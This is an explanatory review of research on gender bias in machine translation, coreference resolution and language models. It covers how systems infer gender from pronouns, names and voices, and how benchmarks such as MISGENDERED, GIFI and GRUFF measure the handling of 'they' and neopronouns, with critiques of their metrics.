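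The best-known examples come from Turkish. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) mentions that Google Translate turned *O bir doktor. O bir hemşire* into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although the pronoun *o* is the same in both sentences. A system translating into English could leave the gender open with "they", but Zahraei and Emami found that even GPT-4 had difficulty staying neutral when the source gave no clue. Spanish and French offer fewer ways to leave gender open when naming an occupation.

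The Basque study tested 15 systems. It used Claude 4 Sonnet to find the occupations in the translations, with 95.5% accuracy in a check of 100 sentences, and took each person's gender from the article or, failing that, the noun's ending. It then compared the results with figures from the Basque employment service for July 2025, using a measure called GRAPE, which Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had introduced. If *p* is the share of masculine translations and *r* the share of men in the occupation, then

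GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

Rearranging this as *p* = *r*(1 + GRAPE) gives the share of masculine translations for each score. The table lists this share for the five strongest cases in Spanish, averaged over all systems.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | GRAPE, masculine | Implied share of masculine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
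| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 104% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

The figure for cashiers is impossible, so at least one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong. Among the other occupations, housekeepers have by far the highest score but the lowest share of masculine translations. Their score is high because very few housekeepers are men, and dividing by a small *r* gives a large result. In an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, GRAPE could never exceed 1, even if every translation were masculine. The scores are therefore a poor way to rank occupations, but the shares clearly show that the systems strongly favour the masculine.

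The researchers attribute part of this preference to the generic masculine. The correlation between a system's use of feminine nouns and women's share of each occupation in labour statistics helps to separate this convention from stereotype. A system that made every occupation masculine would show no correlation, while one that followed social expectations would use more feminine nouns for occupations with more women. In Spanish, the correlation was 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.19 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for the older translation system NLLB-200 and 0.49 for GPT 5. A higher correlation isn't necessarily better, since the system may be guessing people's gender from their jobs.

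The clearest excess of feminine forms came from a misreading of grammar. MADLAD-400, another translation system, often translated *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force. That name is grammatically feminine, like many names of institutions, so the test recorded female officers where the translation mentioned no individual.

The same study also tested translation into Basque, using 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Most systems translated both versions about equally well. Three did significantly better on the masculine versions when these contained a generic masculine, as about 60% of the Spanish sentences did. One such sentence says that Parisians (*los parisinos*) have a reputation for being self-centred. Its feminine version is about Parisian women (*las parisinas*), a narrower and less common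 claim. Changing the gender also changes the meaning, so the difference in quality may have little to do with how systems treat women.

Deniz Albayrak's WinoTR, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, adapts WinoMT to Turkish. It has 4,752 sentences about 40 occupations. Some sentences have a gender cue that fits the occupation's stereotype, some have a cue that goes against it, and some have no cue. Albayrak had DeepL, Google Translate and an OpenAI model translate them into German and Spanish. For sentences with no cue, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype.

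The natural baseline is 50%. If half of the occupations are stereotypically male, as in the English original, a system that used the masculine for everyone would match the stereotype half the time, and so would one that chose at random. A result of 63% is therefore evidence of stereotyping in addition to a masculine default. But a system could reach 63% by using the masculine for 95% of the stereotypically male jobs and the feminine for 31% of the stereotypically female ones, so it could still use the masculine for most nurses and secretaries.

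Albayrak also estimated the effect of the cues with double machine learning, which uses predictive models to filter out the influence of a sentence's other features. Whether a cue fitted the stereotype or went against it had a large effect, but the mere presence of a cue had almost none. Albayrak concludes that the bias is embedded in the systems independently of any cue. The 62.9% figure supports this, but the near-zero effect of a cue's presence adds little. If the sentences with cues include both kinds, cues that fit the stereotype raise the number of stereotypical translations and cues that go against it lower it, so the effects can cancel out even in a system that responds to both.

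In the same proceedings, Xu, Mendes and Hsu show more directly that systems can use a clear clue to gender. They tested translation of 45 occupations from Chinese into Portuguese by two translation services and six language models. When the Chinese gave no clue to gender, between 77.8% and 93.3% of the translations were masculine. When the word for "male" or "female" came directly before the occupation, all eight systems got every sentence right. The systems had more trouble when the only clue was a pronoun in a complex sentence, and in one such condition DeepL got 24.4% of the feminine cases right. GPT, Claude and Qwen did almost equally well with "he" and "she" in all the sentences with pronouns.

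## What goes wrong when pronouns, names or voices are read as identity?

The doctor in a WinoMT sentence is invented and has no gender beyond the pronoun, but a real person's pronoun, first name or vocal pitch is only evidence of their gender identity. Each cue leads to mistakes about different people.

### Pronouns

Devinney and colleagues consider English pronouns one of the better proxies for gender, especially when a study looks beyond "he" and "she". They add that people who go by the same pronoun don't all have the same gender. A non-binary person may go by "she", and so may a man performing in drag. Some people accept several pronouns, and others change theirs, once or repeatedly. Cao and Daumé give the example "Liang saw herself in the mirror... He...". Most readers would assume "he" refers to someone else, but both pronouns could refer to Liang if Liang's gender is fluid or the writer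 got one pronoun wrong.

People also choose pronouns for reasons such as play or politeness, as Gautam (2026) notes in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, citing linguistics research. Gautam therefore wants researchers to measure how systems handle pronouns separately from how they treat women and men, and tested whether doing so affects results.

The test starts from Winogender Schemas (2018), one of the two coreference tests that WinoMT combines. Winogender sentences come in pairs, such as "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined" and "The cashier told the customer that her shift ended soon". The card must be the customer's and the shift the cashier's, whichever pronoun is used. Winogender Schemas took "he" to mean a man and "she" to mean a woman, and compared systems' answers with US labour statistics.

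They also treated all forms of a pronoun as equivalent. Of their 120 sentence templates, 89 use subject forms ("he", "she"), 27 use possessives ("his", "her") and only four use object forms ("him", "her"). This imbalance wouldn't matter if every form only signalled "man" or "woman". To test whether the form makes a difference, Gautam and colleagues built WinoPron, which has 120 templates for each form and 1,440 sentences in all. They also fixed templates that didn't work with "they" or that a system could solve by always choosing the first person mentioned.

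Accuracy varied with the pronoun's form. FLAN-T5-XL, one of the two best language models in the study, resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns correctly, 89.3% of possessives and 81.9% of object pronouns. Gautam suspects that frequency is part of the reason, since "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text.

A system that links "her" to the wrong person may be bad at the task rather than biased, so Gautam counts an error as bias only if the system resolves the same pair of sentences correctly with some other pronoun. Suppose a system gets both cashier sentences right with "his" but chooses the customer both times with "her". It then has a negative bias between "her" and "cashier". If it chose the cashier both times with "her", the bias would be positive.

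This produces a list of biased occupations for every form. Gautam compares two lists, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Identical lists score 1. For SpanBERT-large, a coreference model from 2020, the list for "she" scored 0.29 against the list for possessive "her" and 0 against the list for "her" as an object. The two lists for "her" also had nothing in common, although the word is the same. The smaller SpanBERT-base linked "them" to managers too often and "their" too rarely.

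If these biases reflected how the model treats women, the lists for "she" and "her" should largely agree. One explanation for the disagreement is that a pronoun's role in the sentence matters. Another is that the results depend heavily on the particular sentences, because WinoPron has only one pair of sentences for each occupation and pronoun form, a limitation that Gautam acknowledges. Either way, a wrong answer about "her" and a cashier is weak evidence that a model is biased about women who work as cashiers. The models are old, so the scores are little guide to current systems, but researchers who draw conclusions about women from a few pronoun sentences face the same problem with any model.

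### Names

A first name is usually weaker evidence of gender identity than a pronoun, because someone else chose it. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, review the problems with inferring gender or race from names. They repeat advice from a 1981 study of names in Israel, that a name supports conclusions about the people who gave it rather than the person who has it.

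Names indicate different things in different places. Most societies give girls and boys different names, but South Indian names often indicate caste, and the Chuukese people of Micronesia traditionally give every child a unique name, so a program can't learn what a name indicates from people who had it before. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, which allowed them only after a court judgment. Many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet.

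Associations between names and gender also change over time. Parents in the United States and Israel increasingly choose gender-neutral names, so a list based on one generation can be inaccurate for the next. Adults change their names too, and in one survey, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had done so chose a gender-neutral name.

Programs that infer gender from names commonly handle ambiguous names by either guessing the more likely gender or excluding them, and both methods distort the results. Suppose that 60% of people called Miaoran are women. A program that labels all of them women mislabels the other 40%. Excluding ambiguous names removes a disproportionate number of people with Chinese names. For names with no data at all, one study found that guessing "male" gave the highest accuracy, although that guess mislabels everyone who isn't a man.

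To find out how often a program is wrong, researchers have to ask people how they identify. Lockhart and colleagues asked nearly 20,000 social science authors and found overall error rates for gender and race between 4.6% and 86%, depending on the tool. Most of them lived in the United States, so a company can't use even the lowest error rate to judge how well the tool would work for its users in India.

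The construct validity of a name depends on what it is used to measure. Someone who reads "Madeleine" on a job application will probably picture a woman, so the name is reasonable evidence of how an employer perceives the applicant, but much weaker evidence of the applicant's gender identity. In a study of language technology papers, Mohammad (2020) used names both to count women authors and to examine whether others cite women less. The second use is easier to defend, since people who cite a paper often know only the author's name.

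Gautam and colleagues accept research on the associations language models have with names, but they consider it unacceptable to infer a real person's identity from a name, even in research on fairness. Mohammad defends the practice as a trade-off between the risk of misgendering people and the benefit of exposing inequality. For statistics about a large group, researchers could ask a sample of its members how they identify and use the answers to correct for errors in the inferred identities, which would answer much of the objection about validity.

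The ethical objection still applies if a study publishes a gender label for each person. In 2012, Vogel and Jurafsky published a list of language technology authors that labeled each one male or female, and later studies have reused it. Gautam and colleagues report that such datasets misgender some scientists and list others under names they gave up when they transitioned.

### The cues that human annotators use

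Coreference systems learn from texts in which people have marked whom each pronoun refers to. If these annotators rely on assumptions about gender, the systems learn those assumptions as correct answers. Cao and Daumé tested whether annotators do this with a dataset called MAP ("Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun"). Crowdworkers read Wikipedia passages, each with one selected pronoun and two names, and had to decide which name the pronoun referred to.

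Cao and Daumé removed four kinds of gender cue. They replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, names with an initial and a random surname, and nouns such as "sister" with neutral ones such as "sibling", and they deleted titles such as "Mrs.". With all four changes, "Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt was the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson" became "M. Booth was the younger sibling of T. Schneider". In one set of experiments they removed a single kind of cue from the original text, and in the other they started with all four kinds removed and put cues back.

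Neutralising the pronouns reduced accuracy most. Names also had a significant effect, but gendered nouns and titles did not, perhaps because only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun and 3% a title. Once the pronouns were neutral, hiding the other cues made essentially no further difference. This makes sense, because knowing that someone is a sister only helps a reader who is trying to work out who "she" refers to. Five coreference systems showed mostly the same pattern, at lower accuracy.

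Cao and Daumé conclude that annotators rely mainly on inferences about gender, especially stereotypes. However, the replacement pronouns may account for some of the drop, because "they" can also be plural and many crowdworkers had probably never seen "xey" or "ze". The effect of names is harder to dismiss. Annotators evidently use a first name to judge which pronoun fits a person. This usually gives the right answer in Wikipedia articles, but it is likely to give the wrong one for people whose name and pronoun don't match convention, and a system trained on those annotations would learn the mistake. Cao and Daumé suggest hiring or consulting people with relevant personal experience.

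### Voice

A system that translates speech directly can use the pitch of the speaker's voice to choose between *sono nata* and *sono nato*. Pitch is an unreliable guide for children, for some transgender people and for people with vocal impairments. Gaido and colleagues therefore tested systems that also received the gendered forms the speaker accepts.

They compared three designs. The base system received only the audio. The second also received a tag for feminine or masculine forms. For the third, they trained two copies of the base system further, one on talks by speakers described as "she" and one on talks by speakers described as "he", and used the copy that matched the speaker. They tested all three on MuST-SHE segments in which people talk about themselves.

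The last two columns of the table show a further experiment, in which Gaido and colleagues gave the systems the opposite tag for each speaker. They counted a translation as correct if it followed the tag.

| System, English to Italian | Feminine forms | Masculine forms | All forms | Man's voice, feminine tag | Woman's voice, masculine tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 33.6% | 80.5% | 56.3% | – | – |
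| One system with a tag | 69.8% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| Two specialised systems | 79.8% | 95.1% | 87.0% | 64.6% | 94.2% |

The specialised systems gained about 30 points overall, in both French and Italian, with no loss in general translation quality. The base system did badly with women even though its input included their voices. It had been trained partly to imitate a text translation system, which had no access to the voice and got only 16.2% of the feminine forms right. A final stage of training directly on human translations helped, but much of the masculine default remained.

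When the voice and the tag disagreed, the single system followed the tag less than half the time in Italian. Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems rely only on the gender information they receive, whatever the voice. This is true of women's voices with a masculine tag, but with men's voices and a feminine tag accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 79.8% when the voice matched the tag. The two figures come from different sentences, so the voice may not explain the whole difference. Still, a woman with a deep voice might get masculine forms about a third of the time even after telling the system to use feminine ones. The experiment only simulates her situation, because the talks included very few speakers whose voices differ from what listeners expect.

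Newer systems differ in how much they use the speaker's voice. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) examined this with probes, which are programs trained to predict the speaker's gender from a model's internal activity. The probes worked on encoder-decoder models built for speech translation, but poorly or not at all on models that attach a speech component to a text translation system. The better a probe could predict gender, the more accurately the model chose gender endings for words about the speaker. Models on which the probes failed tended to use the masculine.

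Inferring gender from pitch can raise benchmark scores while working against the interests of some speakers. A model that does this will score higher on MuST-SHE than one that always uses the masculine, and will make fewer errors overall, because most speakers' voices fit the grammatical forms they accept. But the remaining errors will fall on people whose voices don't fit, and a higher score could hide those errors. Asking speakers which forms they want would help both groups, if the system then used those forms.

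### Word lists and plausible sentences

Word lists that include terms such as "uterus" rely on an assumed link between identity and the body, and Devinney and colleagues found the same assumption in word pairs. One well-known study classified the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as appropriate. But these are two different diseases, whereas "king" and "queen" differ mainly in gender. Some men have ovaries, and some women have a prostate. Even pairs without anatomical terms may differ in more than gender, as with "spinster", which is an insult, and "bachelor", which isn't.

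Similar assumptions affect which sentences researchers consider possible. To produce balanced data, they often swap the gendered words in a text, which turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Papers in the survey by Devinney and colleagues call this sentence "meaningless", "nonsensical" or biologically inaccurate. It is statistically unlikely in English, but it is easy to understand and true of some transgender men. Researchers who remove it from the data as an error teach the system to treat accurate statements about these men's medical histories as mistakes.

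Researchers have to exclude some swaps. Calling Queen Elizabeth II "he" would misgender a particular person. But not everyone called Elizabeth is a queen or goes by "she", and Devinney and colleagues mention King Elizabeth, a character in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. They recommend distinguishing words that refer to a known individual from words that refer to unknown people or to groups. Whether a sentence about a known individual is right depends on facts about that person, but when the person is unknown, a name or a body part can only make one pronoun more likely.

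### Guessing who wrote a text

Some programs try to infer an author's gender, and current language models will do so from a short phrase. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models 40 short phrases in the style of a primary-school child, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and the same sentence about a Superman action figure. For each phrase, they asked each model ten times to imagine a writer with a name, an age and a gender.

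They coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, and measured how far the answers departed from the stereotype:

I(phrase) = mean of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 0. Bolzoni and Capraro looked for bias by comparing scores for feminine and masculine phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 departed from the stereotype more often for feminine phrases. Qwen3.6, for example, scored 0.25 for these and exactly 0 for masculine ones, so it sometimes paired a boy with a doll but never a girl with an action figure. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, although Claude's result was no longer significant without the six phrases that state the writer's gender outright.

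The other five models showed no significant difference, but a model that gave the stereotypical answer every time would also show no bias by this measure. GPT-5.5 scored 0.098 and 0.093, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.115 and 0.120. Even allowing for the phrases that state the gender and for "non-binary" answers, which count as half a departure, both must have given the stereotypical answer at least 70% of the time. The writers are imaginary and the prompt demands a gender, so no single answer is wrong. A company that asked a model the same question about its customers would get equally specific answers, and some of those would be wrong.

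French seems to offer much better evidence, because its endings distinguish a woman's *je suis soulagée* ("I'm relieved") from a man's *je suis soulagé*. Earlier research found that a program that simply looks for such endings after "I am" identifies women and men more accurately than machine learning does. Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Characterizing Non-binary French*, examined whether this approach could also work for non-binary people. In social media and forum posts by people who had explicitly described themselves as non-binary, they found 1,564 relevant expressions by 137 authors.

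| Form after "I am" | Expressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 885 | 57% |
| Same form for everyone, or otherwise neutral | 406 | 26% |
| Feminine | 177 | 11% |
| Non-binary, such as *content.e* ("happy") | 96 | 6% |

Only 24 of the 137 authors used a non-binary form, and more than half of these forms came from a single forum. Of the 21 authors with at least ten expressions, 13 used almost only masculine forms, apart from neutral ones. A program that relied on endings would classify most non-binary authors as men or women.

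Flesch and Burnett also considered variation as a clue that someone is non-binary, since some non-binary authors alternate between masculine and feminine forms. Five of 23 non-binary authors (22%) varied a lot, compared with two of 19 women (11%) and two of 38 men (5%). Some of the variation among women and men is just spelling, because the feminine *-e* in words like *désolée* ("sorry") is silent. These samples are tiny, but they show why the clue would work badly in practice. If 2% of a website's users were non-binary and the rest were evenly divided between women and men, about 8% of users would vary a lot at these rates, and only about one in 19 of those would be non-binary.

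The same endings are good evidence of which forms a writer accepts. Someone who always writes *je suis soulagé* will probably accept the masculine in a French translation, whatever their gender identity. A translation system needs only that information, so it doesn't need to infer the writer's gender identity.

### What can happen to the person

Being misgendered by software can hurt even if it has no other consequences. Flesch and Burnett cite interviews with transgender and non-binary people about programs that recognise gender. Some thought it worse to be misgendered by a machine than by a person, and one compared the effect to "death by a thousand paper cuts". Software also misgenders cisgender people. In a survey of 109 Twitter users, 19% said the company had inferred their gender incorrectly. Women, non-binary people, and gay and bisexual men reported errors more often than straight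 men.

Companies use inferred gender for advertising, and it can also influence decisions about hiring and credit. People may never learn that a program has inferred their gender, which makes it hard to correct a mistake or challenge a decision based on the inference.

A correct guess about someone's gender identity can do more damage than a wrong one. A program that reliably recognised non-binary authors could reveal something they had told only a few people. Flesch and Burnett warn that a hostile government could use it to find and persecute them. Better accuracy would increase this danger. To protect the people in their own data, Flesch and Burnett published the "I am" expressions with a few surrounding words instead of the full posts.

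They still see a use for such programs in research on inequality, because statistics that count only women and men leave non-binary people out of the evidence for policy. They propose to combine grammatical forms with explicit statements such as "I'm non-binary", check samples by hand and label unclear cases "unknown gender". Such a program would leave many authors unclassified, which is acceptable for estimating broad patterns but would make it less attractive to an advertiser who wants a label for every user.

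## How do systems treat people who are not called he or she?

A system doesn't have to guess which forms a person accepts if the text states them. For example, "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr" gives a program the pronouns it needs for the next sentence about Aamari. A program that instead wrote "he" for Aamari and everyone else who goes by "xe" or "they" could still get a perfect score on a test with only "he" and "she" sentences.

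### Recognising a pronoun as a pronoun

In 2020, Cao and Daumé presented GICoref, an early test of how systems treat people who are not called "he" or "she". Its 95 documents, written by and about transgender people, are Wikipedia articles about people with non-binary identities, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction whose authors gave permission. Of the pronouns in them, 35% are "they", 27% "he", 20% "she" and 18% neopronouns. Cao and Daumé marked by hand which words refer to the same person, then ran five coreference systems dating from 2010 to 2017 on the documents.

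The best system reached an F1 of about 34%. One of the five, Stanford's neural system, scores 60% on a standard test set, but the pronouns may not explain the whole drop, because fan fiction and magazine articles may be harder for other reasons. Cao and Daumé's count of how often the systems detected a pronoun at all, whether or not they linked it to the right person, is simpler and more informative. Every system detected at least 95% of the instances of "he" and "she". On average, they detected about 90% of the instances of "they" and about 13% of the neopronouns. Two systems detected no neopronouns, so the other three must have averaged around 22%.

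A program that doesn't recognise "xyr" as a pronoun can't link it to anyone, so it fails before any stereotype could play a part. Cao and Daumé describe a search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person, and so overlooks pages about someone who goes by "xe". A grammar checker might also mark "hirself" as a mistake throughout an author's own biography.

### What non-binary people expected to go wrong

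Cao and Daumé worked out these harms themselves, while Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) asked non-binary people about them in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Their anonymous, unpaid survey went out through social media and mailing lists, and 19 people familiar with AI replied. Sixteen used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe", and six used more than one set of pronouns.

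The respondents read definitions of representational and allocational harm and tried public demonstrations of three kinds of program: coreference resolution, machine translation and named entity recognition, which finds the names of people and places in a text. The questions were about what harms could occur and did not suggest any. For each program, at least 16 of the 19 respondents could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. They mentioned misgendering for all three and rated the harms of translation as the most severe.

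They also described harms in particular settings. Social media sites might flag LGBTQ posts too readily, miss abuse aimed at non-binary people, or reveal someone's former name by linking their accounts. An insurer's software might reject a claim because the diagnosis didn't seem to match the patient's pronouns. Software that marks schoolwork might treat singular "they" and neopronouns as bad grammar.

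All but two of the respondents were white, most lived in the United States, and Dev and colleagues intended the survey mainly as a trial of its design. The survey is good evidence about which harms to look for, but it can't show how often they occur. Later tests mostly measure misgendering, perhaps because it is much easier to count than harms such as rejected insurance claims.

### Filling in a declared pronoun

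*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tests whether language models use a person's stated pronouns. Each item gives the person's pronouns and leaves a gap for one, as in "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The items combine 50 such templates with 500 names and 11 sets of pronouns, eight of them neopronouns.

The models didn't write an answer. For each gap, Hossain and colleagues inserted all 11 pronouns in the correct grammatical form and took the one the model found most probable:

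chosen pronoun = argmin L(sentence with pronoun *p*), over all 11 values of *p*

Here L is the model's loss, which is low for text to which the model assigns a high probability. On average, 19 models from seven families got "he" and "she" right 75.9% of the time, "they" 34.2% and neopronouns 7.7%. The result for neopronouns is slightly worse than the 9.1% expected from picking one of the 11 pronouns at random.

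Accuracy for "they" varied widely between models. In the OPT family, the smallest model got 21.2% right and the largest got 94.2%. Names also had a strong effect. When a person's declared pronoun was "he", the models chose it 92.1% of the time for names typical of men but only 34.7% of the time for names typical of women. A test with two categories could also detect that error, but only if it included people whose pronouns don't conventionally go with their names.

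Models likely have difficulty with neopronouns in part because they are rare. In C4, a large collection of web text for training models, "he" occurs in about 220 times as many documents as "xe". Many documents that contain a neopronoun's letters use them for something else, such as "CO" for Colorado. Models also tend to split rare words into fragments, which makes neopronouns harder to learn and to study. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) covers only "he", "she" and "they", which models process as single units.

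Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns from 16.5% to 64.7% but lowered its accuracy on "they" from 92.5% to 80.7%.

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the test into MISGENDERED+ and ran it on the July 2025 versions of five newer models. The table shows the models' accuracy when they were given no worked examples.

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Neopronouns, worst to best |
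|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2023 models | 75.4% | 76.3% | 34.2% | 1.0% to 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3% to 98.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9% to 85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1% to 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2% to 70.0% |

The two best models no longer did worse with neopronouns. Claude was more accurate with every neopronoun than with "he". The two Qwen models still did worse with neopronouns, though the gap was smaller than before. Qwen-Turbo did particularly badly on forms such as "hers" and "xyrs", getting only 34.2% right.

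DeepSeek's result needs a different explanation, because the word "he" appears millions of times in every large language model's training data. When the prompt included worked examples, the model's accuracy rose to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they", so its errors without them probably came from misinterpreting what kind of answer the prompt required. A low score on such a test does not always mean that a model would misgender people.

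Tang and colleagues also added a reverse task, in which a model is given "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must say whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct, although Hossain and colleagues had warned against this inference because a woman or a man may also go by "xe". GPT-4o's score of 99.9% on the neopronoun items therefore shows only that it follows the convention of linking neopronouns to non-binary people.

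### Continuing a text

Filling a gap right after a person's pronouns are declared is about as easy as the task can be. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models write freely, using the same 11 sets of pronouns. Most of the prompts for this part came from TANGO, a 2023 dataset of opening sentences such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film". They then measured the share of pronouns in the continuation that belonged to the right set.

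Claude 4 had the highest mean score on TANGO, 0.75, followed by GPT-4o with 0.73. Both had scored above 90% on every pronoun in MISGENDERED+. Their scores may be lower on TANGO partly because its prompts give the pronoun in passing, whereas a MISGENDERED item begins by declaring it. Continuations without any pronoun also lower the TANGO score, even though repeating someone's name does not misgender them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored badly because almost half of its continuations had no pronoun.

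GIFI itself is the average of seven measures. The one for pronouns is

GDR = 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ is a model's mean accuracy over the 11 sets and σ the standard deviation. Shan and colleagues intend it to reward both accuracy and evenness, but multiplying every accuracy by the same number leaves σ/μ unchanged. A model that got every pronoun right 10% of the time would score a perfect 1. The plain accuracies are more useful than the index, which also ranks DeepSeek V3 among the top models, although a model of the same name came last in MISGENDERED+.

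Two of the other measures use prompts that don't indicate gender, such as "My friend is a doctor". No model continued these with a neopronoun. The formula counts this as bias, because it gives a perfect score only if a model uses "he", "she" and every neopronoun equally often. That target is hard to defend, since nothing in the prompt suggests "xe". The models' rare use of "they" matters more, because "they" would have left the friend's gender open. In sentences about occupations, "they" rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns. Claude 4 wrote "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%.

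Results were more reassuring on the seventh measure, mathematical word problems. Shan and colleagues rewrote 100 problems with each set of pronouns, and the stronger models solved them about equally well whether the person in the problem was called "he", "xe" or "thon".

### Rewriting a text

People often ask language models to summarise or polish their writing, and the models can change pronouns when they do. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) collected 640 short English texts from 100 native speakers. Each text identifies a person by a particular kind of name, occupation, title or family term, and either calls them "he", "she" or "they" or uses no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to be funnier. The researchers scored the results with a language model and checked them by hand.

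When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. A social worker mentioned without a pronoun became a "nice lady". In another text, GPT-4o changed a writer's comment about Mrs. Thompson from "They've been on top of everything" to "she has meticulously managed all details". It left "they" unchanged inside a quotation in the same text, so it had evidently processed the word.

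The rates were highest for titles and family terms. This may be partly because Kotek and colleagues forbid any gendered pronoun that the original lacks, so "he" for "the husband" seems to count as an error. Other changes are wrong even without that rule. In one, Eli Thompson, who cooks dinner for "the husband", became a woman waiting for "her husband". In another, "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" became a joke about "the Jacksons", which replaces one neighbour with a family.

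Newer models probably make that last mistake less often. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (November 2026), Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 language-model set-ups to classify uses of "they" on Reddit as plural, generic ("any expert ... their") or about one specific person. GPT-3 had failed at this kind of task in 2022, but the best model in Hartmann's test, Kimi K3, got 94.5% of the 174 items right. A majority vote among the human annotators got 86.2%, and only one person beat the model, with 95.7%.

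The best models can therefore now understand singular "they". But Hartmann groups non-binary people with people whose gender the writer doesn't know, and labeling a pronoun on request is easier than preserving it while rewriting a paragraph for another purpose.

### German pronouns and stereotypes

German gives more clues to gender than English because its articles and nouns also carry gender. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) uses this to test two neopronouns, *xier* and *en*, alongside *er* ("he") and *sie* ("she"). A vet can be *der Tierarzt*, *die Tierärztin* or one of two gender-neutral forms, *de Tierarzte* and *dier Tierarzt\*in*. An opening sentence usually introduces the vet with a pronoun, and a later sentence has a gap for the same pronoun. Up to five distractor sentences between them describe someone else with a different pronoun. The seven models tested included some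 with 70 billion parameters, but no chat or reasoning models.

Without an opening sentence, the models almost always matched *er* and *sie* to the noun, but almost never matched a neutral noun with a neopronoun. Mewes and colleagues accepted either neopronoun as correct, so random guessing among the four options would have been right half the time. When the opening sentence included the neopronoun, the models could reuse it.

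Distractors about another person reduced accuracy for every pronoun, mostly because the models repeated that person's pronoun. People made no mistakes on a sample of 600 items. Averaged over all the settings with an opening sentence, accuracy was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. Of the two neopronouns, *xier* did as well as the traditional pronouns, though with much more variation, and *en* did far worse, so a single figure for neopronouns would hide the difference. The test has no items for people who go by *dey* or by no pronoun in German, as some non-binary speakers do.

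Averages can also hide differences between groups in tests of stereotypes. These tests use sentence pairs like those in CrowS-Pairs, and a score above 50% means the model favours the stereotype. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) contains 167 stereotypes, checked by 43 queer Dutch speakers. The mean score over all identities was close to neutral, but scores for transgender and non-binary people were consistently high, reaching 97% in some models.

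In German, measured bias against non-binary people depends heavily on the test sentences. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports bias of over 60% on items translated from English but an average of 35.7% on newly written German ones. That average includes 84.4% for German BERT and 10.4% for a related multilingual model. All eight models tested are small and old.

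### Do the tests agree with each other?

MISGENDERED and GRUFF measure which pronoun a model assigns the highest probability in a sentence written by researchers. GIFI and ProText evaluate text that models generate. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined whether the two approaches give the same results. They converted MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF (the English original of GRUFF) so that each could be used both ways. For example, they cut off a MISGENDERED item before the gap and let the model continue. They tested six open models with "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

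The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Much of the agreement on the other items can come from chance. If two unrelated tests each find the right pronoun 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For TANGO, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the model and pronoun. For MISGENDERED, it was close to zero in almost every case, so whether a model ranked the right pronoun first was practically no help in predicting whether it would then write it.

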